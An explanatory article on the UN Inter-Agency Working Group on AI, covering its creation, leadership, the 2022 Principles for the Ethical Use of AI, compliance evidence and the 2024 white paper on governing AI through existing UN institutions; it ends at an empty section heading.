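# The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence

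## What the working group was and who led it

The Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (IAWG-AI) was a body of United Nations officials who coordinated their organisations' work on AI. The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), where UN organisations align their policies and programmes, created it in October 2020 and ended its mandate in October 2025. Its co-leads were UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for telecommunications. The working group wrote ten principles for the UN's use of AI (2022) and a white paper on AI governance (2024). ITU and UNESCO have since continued it under the same name as a stand-alone group.

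### Why the UN needs a body of this kind

The UN has no single chain of command. The Secretariat answers to the Secretary-General, but the UN also includes agencies, funds, programmes and institutes, many of which have their own governing bodies and budgets. Any of them is usually called a "UN entity". ITU's member states, for example, elect its leaders and the 48 countries on its Council, which ITU describes as its governing body between its four-yearly conferences. UNESCO answers to a General Conference of its own members. The Secretary-General cannot order either agency to adopt a policy on AI, so the entities have to agree on any common policy.

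Nearly all of them now have a stake in AI. ITU compiles a yearly inventory of AI projects across the UN system. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) lists 729 projects from 53 entities for 2024, up from 406 projects the year before. Entities that build tools separately can easily pay twice for the same thing. A task force on the UN's internal use of AI called for closer cooperation partly for this reason, warning of "a risk of duplicating efforts and resources" if agencies' work on AI stayed in silos (UN Chief Executives Board, 2024). A government that asks two agencies for advice on AI may also get two different answers.

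### From the working group to the Chief Executives Board

The working group reported to HLCP, which brings together senior officials from across the UN system, including bodies as independent as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. HLCP reports to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), where the heads of 31 UN entities meet under the Secretary-General.

Policy texts were approved in stages. Officials in the working group drafted a text and consulted their own organisations. HLCP then approved the content, sometimes subject to final edits, and sent it to CEB. CEB endorsed it, making it a common position of the heads of the entities. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) records a typical case from another field, in which HLCP approved a common approach to organised crime "for onward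 transmission to CEB for endorsement", but only "took note" of the joint actions for carrying it out, meaning that it acknowledged them without adopting them.

UN officials do not always distinguish between "approve" and "endorse". According to the Board's current page about the group, *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, HLCP approved the terms of reference. According to an earlier version, *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the group approved them itself and HLCP then endorsed them. That difference matters little here. The scope of CEB's endorsement matters more, because it was the strongest approval available in the chain. It commits the heads of the entities politically, but it does not change any entity's mandate and cannot bind the governments that sit on the governing bodies.

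CEB has a second committee, the High-level Committee on Management (HLCM), for the UN system's internal administration. After a joint session of the two committees in October 2023, HLCM set up the AI task force mentioned above. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Terms of Reference* (2024) gave that task force the job of developing a framework for the use of AI within the UN system. HLCP was formally responsible for policy and programmes, and HLCM for the UN's own operations, but their work overlapped because HLCP's working group had by then already written the principles for the UN's own use of AI.

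All of this was coordination among secretariats, the staff of international organisations, and was separate from negotiation among member states. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence involved both. In 2020 UN officials, who could suggest wording but had no vote, sent joint comments on a draft to the expert group writing it. Governments then negotiated the text, and UNESCO's General Conference adopted it in 2021.

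The working group was even further from regulating AI companies. At the HLCP meeting that discussed those comments, members called corporations "duty bearers" and wanted them to assess the impact of AI systems before using them, but the members could only ask for stronger language in a recommendation addressed to states. Only governments, or a body they have given the power to, can require a company to do anything, and the working group had no such power.

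### Origins, 2017 to 2020

CEB and HLCP began to examine the UN's role in AI in 2017. Their first large product was a UN-wide "strategic approach and road map" on AI capacity development, which means helping countries build the skills and institutions they need. In 2019, HLCP approved the strategy and CEB endorsed it. ITU led its implementation.

Under the road map, ITU was to work through existing mechanisms rather than a new body, and it relied on the UN entities that already supported its annual AI for Good summit. The UN Chief Executives Board's (CEB) *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020) contains an early progress report from Preetam Maloor, then head of ITU's Emerging Technologies Division. He told the committee that ITU was comparing existing AI initiatives with the road map's plan of action to find the gaps. With the UN Environment Programme,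 it was also listing AI resources inside and outside the UN that entities might use. This groundwork was useful, but a year after CEB endorsed the road map, the work was still mostly stocktaking.

Separately, in November 2019, UNESCO's member states asked it to prepare the first global standard on the ethics of AI, and an expert group published a draft in May 2020. HLCP assembled a drafting group of twelve UN entities, led by UNESCO and including ITU, to write a joint UN response. The committee had planned to discuss the ethics of AI in Paris that April, but it cancelled the meeting because of the pandemic and met by video on 29 July instead. Guy Ryder of the International Labour Organization chaired the July meeting.

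Members generally supported the joint response but wanted it to be more ambitious. Several wanted it to argue for a stronger international legal framework, and some asked how to choose between conflicting ethical principles. Some also feared that undefined terms would make the recommendation harder to put into practice. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, who moderated the discussion, replied that the UN system might have no agreed definition of either "artificial intelligence" or "ethics", and that searching for one could distract from the recommendation's purpose.

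At the same meeting, HLCP discussed the drafting group's proposal for a permanent forum, an inter-agency working group on the ethics of AI that UNESCO could coordinate. Members liked the idea but disagreed about its scope. The group could cover only the ethics of AI, or also other AI questions such as data protection and the environment. It could also cover the ethics of biotechnology, neurotechnology and other new fields, or digital issues as broad as internet connectivity. Members also suggested several entities to lead the group alongside UNESCO. Ryder deferred the matter to the autumn.

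The UN's High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) created a time-limited group on AI, led by UNESCO and ITU, at its fortieth session. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of 40th Session* (2020) dates that session to 1 and 14 October 2020. The group's scope was broader than that of the ethics group in the original proposal, but much narrower than that of a forum on all new technologies. The Board said the group's purpose was to support both UNESCO's work on ethics and ITU's road map.

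### Tasks, members and workstreams

The working group first met in March 2021. Its terms of reference, which date from the same month, gave it four tasks:

- to facilitate the exchange of information within the UN system;
- to strengthen the system's internal capacity on AI;
- to complement and contribute to existing efforts;
- to facilitate cooperation among entities in capacity building for member states.

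These tasks are modest. Only the last concerns work outside the UN, and even there the group was to help entities cooperate, not to run programmes itself. Nothing in the list allowed it to allocate money, inspect an entity's AI systems or overrule an entity that preferred to act independently.

Membership grew anyway. ITU's *Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* (2022), the programme for a June 2022 session in Geneva, announced presentations by colleagues from 40 UN agencies. In the *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance*, the working group reported that it had "over 40" entities, and by December 2025 ITU counted more than 50. The total can exceed CEB's 31 members because Secretariat departments and other bodies without their own seat on the Board could take part separately.

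Smaller teams did much of the work. The first workstreams included ethics and human rights, capacity development, education, justice, industry and foresight, and one team took on guidelines for how UN entities buy AI products. Each workstream had a lead and reported to the full group, and to HLCP when necessary. ITU (2024) told its Council in a briefing that there were more than ten workstreams. Besides the two main texts, the results it listed included tools for assessing a country's readiness for AI and an inventory of the UN's AI initiatives.

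The full group met in private. ITU's *Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* (2023) is the public notice of one such meeting, a two-hour, invitation-only session in Geneva on 15 March 2023. The agenda covered current and new workstreams, that year's AI for Good summit and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN member states adopted in 2024. The named participants included a nuclear fusion specialist from the International Atomic Energy Agency and a human rights officer, which gives some idea of the range of work the group had to cover.

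### The two co-chairs and their representatives

The group had two leads because it had two origins. UNESCO contributed the work on ethics, including the Recommendation that its members were about to negotiate. ITU contributed technical standards and was already responsible for the 2019 road map. By the end of 2025, it had published or was developing more than 470 AI standards. The Board said the pairing united the UN's "ethical and technological pillars". The division was not strict, since Maloor had told HLCP that the road map also took account of ethics and human rights.

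Maloor was ITU's representative before Tomas Lamanauskas. The June 2022 programme names Maloor and Clare Stark, a UN coordination officer at UNESCO, as co-leads. According to Stark's biography in ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10*, the group aimed to strengthen the "ethical development and deployment of AI" in support of the UN's development goals for 2030.

More senior people later took over as co-leads. Lamanauskas was elected ITU's Deputy Secretary-General in 2022, and by June 2024 ITU was naming him and Ramos as the co-leads. The date of the change is uncertain. The notice for the March 2023 meeting lists Maloor and Stark without the title of co-lead. The two pairs may have worked side by side for a time, one at the political level and the other on daily business.

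In July 2020, before the group existed, Ramos told HLCP that the UN had a strong leadership role to play in developing technology ethically, and that its impact would depend on how well its entities coordinated and used their respective strengths. She regarded UNESCO's Recommendation as a starting point that would need capacity building and policy support.

By October 2025 UNESCO had a different representative, Max Kendrick, AI Coordinator and Senior Adviser in the office of its Director-General. He and Lamanauskas presented the group's final report to HLCP. Their emphasis was more practical than Ramos's. They stressed coherence across the UN system and responding to member states' requests, and they promoted a searchable catalogue of the UN's AI projects as a way to reduce duplication and find partners.

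It is unclear who has represented UNESCO since then. ITU's biography *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany* records that he became Director-General on 15 November 2025, six weeks after Kendrick had spoken from the previous Director-General's office. Ramos's former post is vacant in MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), a chart of UNESCO's headquarters that Japan's education ministry issued in April. The chart lists Lídia Brito, who heads UNESCO's sector for Africa and external relations, in brackets beside the post, probably because she was covering it. ITU's page about the present body, *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, names the two agencies as the joint secretariat but no individuals. Kendrick is therefore the last UNESCO representative on record, and may or may not still hold the role.

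ITU's position is clearer, though about to change. Lamanauskas remains Deputy Secretary-General until the end of 2026 and is presumably still its representative. On 13 November 2026, ITU's members elected Adel Darwish of Bahrain to succeed him, with 90 of 177 votes, according to TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026). Darwish has run ITU's regional office for the Arab states since 2020. Alexander's *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term. ITU expects the new team to start work on 1 January 2027. Darwish will not necessarily take over the AI role, since Maloor held it as head of a division.

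## The 2022 principles for the UN's own use of AI

### From the Recommendation to the Principles

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its General Conference adopted in November 2021, is addressed to states and is not legally binding. It covers how governments should use and regulate AI. UN entities are not states, so they could find general values in it but no rules for their own AI systems. Guy Ryder, who still chaired HLCP, thought the UN now had to show its commitment to AI ethics in practice, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's record of the committee's video meeting on 28 July 2022.

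By then the working group had a draft ready. UNESCO and the Office of Information and Communications Technology (OICT), the UN Secretariat's technology department, led the workstream that wrote it, with staff from several other entities. OICT was a sensible partner because it runs the Secretariat's shared computing platforms and would have to apply the principles itself.

The 2022 principles closely follow the UNESCO Recommendation, which also has ten principles. They keep seven of these under the same or nearly the same names and split an eighth, "proportionality and do no harm", in two. They leave out public awareness and literacy, which is mainly a task for governments, and replace a principle on governance by many stakeholders with one on inclusion and participation, which an entity can practise in its own projects. They also omit the Recommendation's rejection of AI for social scoring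 and mass surveillance, so an entity would have to rule out these uses through the general tests of harm and necessity.

HLCP approved the draft at the July meeting, on condition that the drafters took account of members' comments. The UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) endorsed it in September as the *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), or "the Principles". The working group also had a practical motive, as it expected that entities with the same ethical rules would find it easier to share data and build AI systems together.

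### What counts as AI, and as ethical

In July 2022, HLCP members again discussed how to define AI, a question that had divided them two years earlier. Clare Stark of UNESCO and Lambert Hogenhout of OICT, who presented the draft, agreed that AI has no single definition. They pointed to the draft's second paragraph, which explains the term and refers to the Recommendation, and accepted that any definition might have to change with the technology. The Recommendation describes AI systems as able to process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, typically with some element of reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control.

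This definition is very broad. It covers chatbots, forecasts of crop failure and arguably spam filters, so an entity or a supplier cannot easily avoid the Principles by calling a product something other than AI. The drawback is that the same ten principles apply to a spam filter and to a model that ranks refugees for resettlement, and they do not distinguish trivial uses from dangerous ones.

The term "ethical approach" also comes from the Recommendation, which treats ethics as a basis for judging and steering AI technologies, guided by human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm. The Principles combine this with human rights and apply both to the whole life of a system, from design and purchase to daily use. An entity that buys a finished product therefore has the same duties as one that builds its own. This matters in practice because outside developers had made most of the AI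 systems in use at UN entities, as the working group's co-leads, Stark and Maloor, told HLCP.

### The ten principles

Four of the principles mainly concern whether an entity should use AI for a task at all. "Do no harm" rules out uses that cause or worsen harm to individuals, groups or their surroundings, and requires entities to monitor both intended and unintended effects. "Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality" requires a legitimate aim within the entity's mandate and a use of AI that goes no further than that aim requires. An entity must justify the kind of AI it chooses as well as the decision to use AI. "Sustainability" extends the assessment to environmental, economic and social effects, including those on future generations. "Inclusion and participation" requires entities to consult the people a system will affect when defining its purpose and identifying its risks.

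Three more principles concern the quality of the system and its data. "Safety and security" requires entities to find and reduce risks throughout the system's life. "Fairness and non-discrimination" covers bias, stigma and the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs. A system could therefore violate this principle despite being accurate on average, if its errors fell mostly on one group. "Right to privacy, data protection and data governance" requires entities to respect people's rights over their data and to have adequate rules for handling it, in line with the privacy principles the UN system adopted in 2018.

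The remaining three principles deal with control and responsibility. "Human autonomy and oversight" requires that people can decide when to use a system, whether to use it in a given situation, and when to override it. "Transparency and explainability" means that people can understand and trace the system's decisions, and that anyone whose rights, services or benefits depend on a decision should learn that AI played a part in it and get the reasons in a form they can understand. "Responsibility and accountability" assigns responsibility for every AI-based decision to people or legal entities. It also requires audits, impact assessments, protection for whistle-blowers and the investigation of harm.

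These last three depend on one another. Staff cannot sensibly override a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and investigators cannot establish what went wrong without a record of who relied on the model and why.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an aid agency offers emergency cash to families after a flood. It receives 40,000 applications and wants to use a model to flag those that look false or duplicated, so that staff can check them before paying. The steps in this hypothetical example follow the Principles.

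The agency first has to define a purpose specific enough to test, such as "finding households that have registered twice" rather than "preventing fraud." It can then ask whether it needs AI at all, since simply comparing names and identity numbers might find most duplicates. If it does need a model, proportionality limits the data it can use. Registration records would be easy to justify, but the applicants' phone locations over the past year would not.

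Next, the agency consults local people before it finalizes the design. They might explain that several families in a village share one phone. A model that treats a shared number as a sign of fraud would flag the poorest applicants most often. The agency could easily correct this before launch, and it would also have to check afterwards whether the model disproportionately flagged women, minorities or displaced people.

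If the model flags a mother's form, her payment stops while staff check it. Under the explainability principle, the agency should tell her that an automated system contributed to the delay and why the model flagged her form, for example because another application lists the same address. Telling her only that her application is under review would not be enough. Once she knows the reason, she can explain that two families live in the house.

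A caseworker must be able to override the flag and release the money, but working conditions matter more than the formal power to do so. A caseworker who has two minutes per file and has to justify overrides, but not refusals, will usually follow the model. The principle requires a meaningful opportunity for human decision-making, and an agency could fail to provide one even if a person signs every file.

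Finally, suppose that the agency wrongly refuses the family and the children go hungry. The Principles require the agency to investigate, identify who was responsible and take appropriate action, but they do not specify compensation, a deadline or a right of appeal to anyone outside the agency.

### Models that nobody can trace

The hypothetical agency could explain a match between two addresses. It would have more trouble explaining a result from a large neural network, because millions or billions of numerical values jointly produce the result and no single step corresponds to a reason. HLCP members called this "black-box" problem an important concern in July 2022, but the Principles contain no special rule for it.

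On a plain reading, explainability means that people can understand and trace a system's decisions, so a model whose decisions nobody can trace does not meet the condition. An entity might answer that it can explain the process around the model: what data went in, how often the model errs, and why a member of staff accepted its advice. It could also use a second program to estimate which facts influenced the result. These safeguards are useful, but the estimate may not match what happened inside the model, and an applicant cannot learn from an error rate for 40,000 applications why her own was refused.

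The plain reading is better where a decision affects someone's benefits or rights. In those cases, an entity should use a traceable model or have a person decide on independent grounds that they can state. Applied strictly to other uses, the same reading would rule out most modern translation software, even for a first draft that a translator then corrects. The text makes no exception for such uses, although one could be argued for on grounds of proportionality.

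The problem grew when OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after CEB's endorsement and large language models spread through offices, including the UN's. A common design called retrieval-augmented generation reduces the problem. A program searches a collection of documents and gives the language model the relevant passages, which the model uses to write its answer. The International Labour Organization's training centre built its assistant AnswerMate this way. Users can check an answer against the passages, but they still cannot trace how the model turned them into the answer.

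### "As a rule"

The principle on human oversight provides that, "as a rule", entities must not cede life-or-death decisions to AI systems. The wording comes from the Recommendation, which uses the weaker "should not". The Principles also extend the ban to other decisions that affect people's fundamental human rights. A decision on food aid in a famine could easily fall within it.

Yet "as a rule" allows exceptions, and the text does not specify what they are or who may approve them. A plausible exception is an emergency system that has to act faster than a person can, such as an automatic shutdown of dangerous equipment, but the phrase does not rule out much worse ones, such as a shortage of staff. An entity that wanted an exception would still have to satisfy the principles on harm, necessity and accountability, so the ban works as a strong presumption, though the entity itself would judge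 whether it had rebutted it.

The word "cede" may leave a bigger gap. An official who approves all of a model's recommendations without reading the files has arguably ceded the decisions, even though the entity's records show a human decision each time. Only the requirement of meaningful oversight closes that gap, and an outsider could not verify that oversight is meaningful without seeing how the staff work.

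### How much force they have

The Principles cover all UN entities and "are to be implemented" across the system. This wording is firmer than an invitation, but two qualifications weaken it: each entity applies the Principles within its own mandate, rules and procedures, and the Principles do not affect its privileges and immunities.

The first qualification follows from the entities' independence. The second matters more to the hypothetical applicant. UN organisations are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so she could not normally ask a local judge to enforce the explainability principle. Realistically, she would have to use the agency's own complaints procedure, if it has one that covers such decisions. The Principles do not create a common body to hear complaints, inspect systems or penalise an entity.

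Before HLCP members approved the text, some called for legal and robust accountability mechanisms and a way to monitor implementation. Members discussed when enforcement action would be appropriate, and one proposal was to certify AI systems before deployment. They also asked for money to put the Principles into effect. Stark and Hogenhout agreed that financing was important and promised further guidance. As follow-up, they had themselves proposed training, technical standards, policies with proper oversight, and assessment frameworks to verify whether a system complied. Ryder closed the discussion by describing the Principles as high-level and in need of further work.

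The working group's later white paper, the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), describes the same problem in AI governance generally. It lists a proliferation of principles without adequate accountability, enforcement or redress among the risks of AI. The paper does not apply this criticism to the UN's own principles, although they fit the description.

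### The HLCM task force

Much of the promised follow-up moved to CEB's management committee, HLCM, whose AI task force began work in early 2024. The task force's terms of reference (UN Chief Executives Board, 2024) required its model policy to align with the Principles and to describe how an entity should evaluate, direct and monitor its use of AI.

HLCM adopted the result, which the UN Chief Executives Board (2025) calls a "Framework for a Model Policy", at a session in Bern in October 2024. It is a template from which each entity can write its own policy. Its main addition is a set of risk categories. Unlike the Principles, these provide a way to put stricter controls on a system that affects people's entitlements than on one that sorts an inbox. The template applies only in entities that adopt it, and each of them decides which category its own systems belong in.

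The task force's second product was a survey, the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024). The task force catalogued projects from predictive analytics for humanitarian aid to automatic translation, and found that entities organised their AI work in different ways. It also collected tools that entities could borrow, including PRISM, a questionnaire for evaluating and prioritising possible uses of AI, and the World Intellectual Property Organization's list of risks to check before buying a commercial AI product. That list may be among the most useful items, since most of the UN's AI systems came from outside suppliers. An entity that does not obtain information about a model before signing the contract will struggle to explain the model's decisions afterwards.

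The tools help an entity choose and manage a system, but they do not give outsiders evidence that the entity complies. They therefore do not amount to the verification that Stark and Hogenhout had proposed.

### Evidence of compliance

The most quoted figure comes from the working group's survey of UN entities in late 2023 for the White Paper. Of the 37 entities that were using or exploring AI, 76 per cent (about 28) had internal guidelines on its use. The rest had none, a year after CEB had endorsed the Principles for all of them.

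The UN Chief Executives Board presents the 76 per cent as a sign of growing maturity. The figure is based on entities' own reports of whether they have guidelines, and does not measure compliance. A guideline might be a page of advice about chatbots that does not mention necessity, explanation or redress. An entity may also ignore its rules, or treat applicants fairly without having any. The figure predates the model policy, and the White Paper still recommended that entities adopt or update internal policies.

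There is little evidence of adoption since then. The World Food Programme (WFP) welcomed the Principles in the month of their endorsement and expected them to give "greater certainty in making AI serve the people at the core of our operations" (WFP, 2022), but this was a statement of intent. No known public list shows which entities wrote policies from the HLCM template in 2025 or 2026, or how those policies differ.

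The number of AI systems to which the Principles apply has grown quickly. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes UN AI projects ranging from humanitarian applications to climate modelling and education. *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies are expanding their use of AI in response to budget cuts and demand from their own staff. Budget cuts also make it harder to pay for the staff time needed for the consultation, human review and audits that the Principles require.

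Auditors have begun to examine related subjects. In its *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026), the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the Secretariat's internal watchdog, examined 41 entities. Thirty-seven of them reported 1,217 digital initiatives between 2020 and mid-2025, some of which used AI. OIOS took its criteria from the Secretary-General's "UN 2.0" modernisation agenda and did not test compliance with the Principles, but some of its findings are relevant to them. Most initiatives had no structured performance indicators and relied on basic usage figures. Usage figures alone don't show whether a tool harms anyone, and monitoring for harm is part of the first principle. OIOS also found that entities involved users in design inconsistently, and only a third of the staff surveyed agreed that digital tools took account of accessibility.

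These results cover all kinds of digital tools, and AI systems may do better or worse than the average. They do not cover agencies outside the Secretariat, such as UNESCO and ITU. OIOS also excluded peacekeeping missions because it planned to begin a separate evaluation of them in 2026.

The Joint Inspection Unit, an independent external body that reviews 28 UN organisations, has a wider reach. The Joint Inspection Unit (2026) included reviews of digital transformation and data governance in its work plan for 2026, but none devoted to AI. The data governance review, which the inspectors expected to finish during the year, could test part of the privacy principle. The Unit can only recommend changes, so the organisations would decide whether to act on its findings. They accepted 79 per cent of its recommendations from 2017 to 2024, and by January 2026 had carried out 81 per cent of those they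 accepted.

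## The 2024 white paper on governing AI through existing institutions

### The request from Copenhagen

By late 2023, governments and experts were debating whether the world needed a new international body to govern AI. Some proposals modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), others on the UN's climate panel. HLCP and HLCM discussed the question at a joint session in Copenhagen on 4 October. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023) names the co-chairs as Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, for HLCP, and Catherine Pollard, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for management, for HLCM.

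The two committees asked the working group for a paper on the institutions and international norms within the UN system that could be used to govern AI. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's overview page, *Artificial intelligence*, the session had already agreed that the UN had many relevant mechanisms and instruments. The working group was not asked whether these were good enough or whether a new agency would do better.

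The paper was intended for both the UN system and the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group formed that same month at the Secretary-General's initiative to recommend how the world should govern AI. The working group shared its preliminary findings with the Advisory Body's co-chairs in December 2023 and had a full draft ready for HLCP in March 2024.

### The survey

The working group reviewed the literature on proposed AI institutions and surveyed 57 UN entities, of which 45 replied. It then interviewed ten of them by video for 45 to 60 minutes each. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's final White Paper, the group chose the ten for the relevance and depth of their answers, looking for entities that had AI instruments or had dealt with comparable problems. This was a sensible way to collect examples, but it made failures hard to find because an entity with little to report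 was unlikely to get an interview.

Most respondents put data bias, discrimination and the widening digital divide (the gap between people with and without access to digital technology) among the top three AI risks for the UN to address. Misinformation, hasty deployment without safeguards and cybersecurity came next. Almost all respondents chose strengthening public administrations as the priority for action, followed by AI literacy and digital public infrastructure.

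The ranking shows what UN entities thought the UN should work on, not which risks they considered most dangerous. An entity may reasonably prioritize a problem it has the staff and mandate to tackle. Many of the respondents already train government officials, so they were partly endorsing more of their own work.

### More than 50 instruments

The respondents named over 50 laws and other instruments, which the working group sorted by how closely they relate to AI. Some deal with AI itself, such as UNICEF's policy guidance on AI for children, which Scotland has used in its AI strategy. Others cover related subjects such as data and copyright. The Berne Convention, for example, protects literary and artistic works and is relevant to whether companies may train language models on copyrighted text. The remaining instruments are general rules that could apply to AI, such as the International Covenant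 on Civil and Political Rights. A government that has ratified the Covenant must respect the right to a fair trial even when its courts use AI.

Unlike guidance, a treaty binds the states that have ratified it. The list at the end of the White Paper has about 70 entries and marks 25 of them as binding, but none of the 25 is in the category on AI. Every UN text written specifically about AI was therefore voluntary, and the binding texts had to be interpreted to apply to AI because most of their drafters did not know about machine learning.

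Interpreting existing agreements to cover AI can work well. In 2019, the UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child issued guidelines on a protocol against the sexual exploitation of children. The guidelines do not mention AI, but they encourage states to include "representations of non-existing children" in their laws on abuse material, and the working group pointed out that this makes them directly relevant to deepfakes. They stayed useful because they describe the harm rather than the technology used to cause it. An older treaty would be much less help in working out how a company should test a general-purpose model before releasing it.

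The list is also uneven, with a Latin American AI index and a guide to lean manufacturing alongside the human rights treaties. It marks the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction as binding, although it is voluntary. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024), Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO told the committee that the working group had identified over 50 "normative instruments". Some of the entries, however, are reports or tools that set no norms.

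### Four functions and their models

The working group compared institutions by what they do.

For scientific assessment, the working group studied the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has 195 member governments, and a similar panel on biodiversity that 94 governments founded in 2012. Both bring experts together to assess existing research, so that governments can negotiate from a shared account of the facts. The working group concluded that independent experts from many disciplines make international agreement easier. It also noted that the climate panel grew out of years of environmental diplomacy and that, in AI, a small number of mostly private organisations control much of the information about research and safety. This control weakens the comparison, because scientists can measure the atmosphere independently but need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased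 AI model.

ITU, UNESCO and the International Labour Organization (ILO) were the main models for setting norms and standards. At ITU, companies and academics help to write technical standards, and a fast-track procedure can approve one in as little as five weeks. Compliance is voluntary unless national law or ITU's radio regulations require it. UNESCO starts with expert advice. One of its commissions published a preliminary study on AI ethics in 2018, which led to the Recommendation three years later. The ILO gives trade unions and employers an equal place beside governments, and it adopts labour standards after years of research and two rounds of consultation.

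Faster procedures leave less time to build broad consent. Five weeks may be enough to agree on a data format, but a rule on dismissing workers by algorithm would have little authority if unions had no time to discuss it. The ILO has partly solved this problem in its maritime convention, which lets states opt out of later amendments instead of requiring them to ratify each one. The working group also acknowledged that companies may have no commercial reason to adopt standards for basic research, and that developing countries and civil society need more help to take part in writing them.

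For monitoring, the working group looked at the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The IAEA verifies under legally binding agreements that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose penalties. ICAO and IMO audit states against their standards but cannot punish them.

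ICAO's standards nevertheless matter because countries enforce them against one another. The United States, for instance, can bar noncompliant flights from its airspace. The working group took this example from Robert Trager and colleagues, who proposed a similar system for AI in 2023. Under their proposal, an international body would certify countries whose regulators met agreed standards, and other countries could refuse AI products from those that failed.

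The paper's last comparison covered institutions that share resources or support development. The 23 member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, share its cost of over a billion Swiss francs a year. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for programmes that local partners design, and ties funding to results. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) works through country offices and helps governments assess how ready they are for AI. The working group saw a case for pooling money in AI too, since industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and universities only three. CERN and the Global Fund are not part of the UN system, although UNESCO helped found CERN in the 1950s.

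### Why AI is harder to inspect

The working group gave two reasons why the methods of the nuclear, aviation and maritime agencies do not carry over directly to AI. The political reason is that governments still disagree about safety thresholds for AI, while companies release new systems at a record pace. By contrast, governments spent decades agreeing on what makes aircraft, ships and nuclear plants safe, and an aircraft may not fly until it meets the criteria.

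The other reason is practical. Inspectors know where to find an aircraft or a store of uranium, but AI systems are scattered among many users, and developers release some models for anyone to download and copy. A compressed version of a model can run on an ordinary laptop.

This practical objection is strong for models already in circulation but weaker for the largest ones still in training. Elsewhere in the White Paper, the working group observed that only a few companies and countries design and make the chips needed to train them. Inspectors might therefore be able to monitor the big data centres where developers train these models, even if they could not track every copy afterwards. The working group did not consider this possibility separately.

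The white paper still left room for inspection. It made a case for internationally coordinated minimum safety standards and for certifying high-risk systems, with different procedures for different sectors. It also suggested that AI regulators could learn from the older agencies' practical experience, including how many auditors they need, what happens after a failed audit, and how long countries take to agree on a standard, which in some cases is several years.

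### The argument for a network

The working group's main argument runs through several chapters of the White Paper. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI affects many fields, which fall under the mandates of different UN entities.
2. Governing it takes several functions, from scientific assessment to monitoring.
3. UN entities already perform these functions.
4. No single institutional model suits all of them.
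5. The UN should therefore build on a network of existing bodies and divide the functions among them.

AI crosses the mandates of UN agencies. The World Health Organization knows how to evaluate a diagnostic tool, and the International Labour Organization understands hiring. General-purpose models are harder to oversee because the same model can serve a hospital, a school and an employer. If a fault in its training causes errors in all three, each agency can deal with the errors in its own field, but none oversees the developer. The working group expected agencies to cooperate in certifying such models but did not propose which should lead.

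The second premise, that governing AI requires several functions, is true, but one organisation can perform more than one of them. The IAEA itself publishes safety standards, inspects nuclear material and provides tools for national regulators.

The claim that UN entities already perform the functions is the weakest part of the argument. The working group wrote that the surveyed entities had "already tested" these functions, which is true of standards and training for AI. For monitoring and enforcement, however, the entities' experience is with aircraft, ships and nuclear material. That experience would help anyone designing an audit of AI models, but the White Paper gives no example of a UN entity that carries out such audits. The working group also found no internationally coordinated way to obtain redress for harm caused by AI, apart from voluntary efforts to record incidents.

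The comparison of institutions supports the fourth premise well. It is a good reason not to copy the IAEA for every purpose, but it does not rule out a new body for a purpose that existing ones serve badly. To reach its conclusion, the working group also needed to show that existing bodies can fill the gaps or that a new one would not be worth creating, but it did not compare these options. The White Paper's main example of a network is cybersecurity, where ITU helps countries with technical defences, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime handles cybercrime, and other offices deal with human rights and military uses. The paper describes this division of labour but gives no evidence that it has reduced attacks.

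The white paper lacks evidence on effectiveness more generally. The working group expressly declined to judge the quality of the instruments it listed, yet it called them a "strong foundation" for further norms. It also advised the UN to build on its "more impactful initiatives" without identifying them. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), writing for two civil society organisations, had made a similar complaint about the Advisory Body's interim report, which cited existing institutions as examples of cooperation but did not analyse how effective they were for governing AI.

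The working group also had a stake in the paper's conclusion. Its members worked for the institutions under study, ITU and UNESCO led the project, and colleagues from across the UN system reviewed the draft. The conclusion may still be right, and insiders were well placed to describe how their procedures work, but they had less reason than outsiders to report that a procedure had failed or that another organisation should take over.

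The White Paper's largest omission concerns extreme risks. It opens by mentioning world leaders' concerns about the existential risks of AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, but later leaves the UN's role in addressing them, and in responding to complex AI-driven attacks on states, to "further deliberations". Such risks are the hardest for a network of specialised agencies to handle, since they may not belong to any one agency's field. The working group therefore did not test its argument where the case for a new institution is probably strongest.

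### The Advisory Body's criticism

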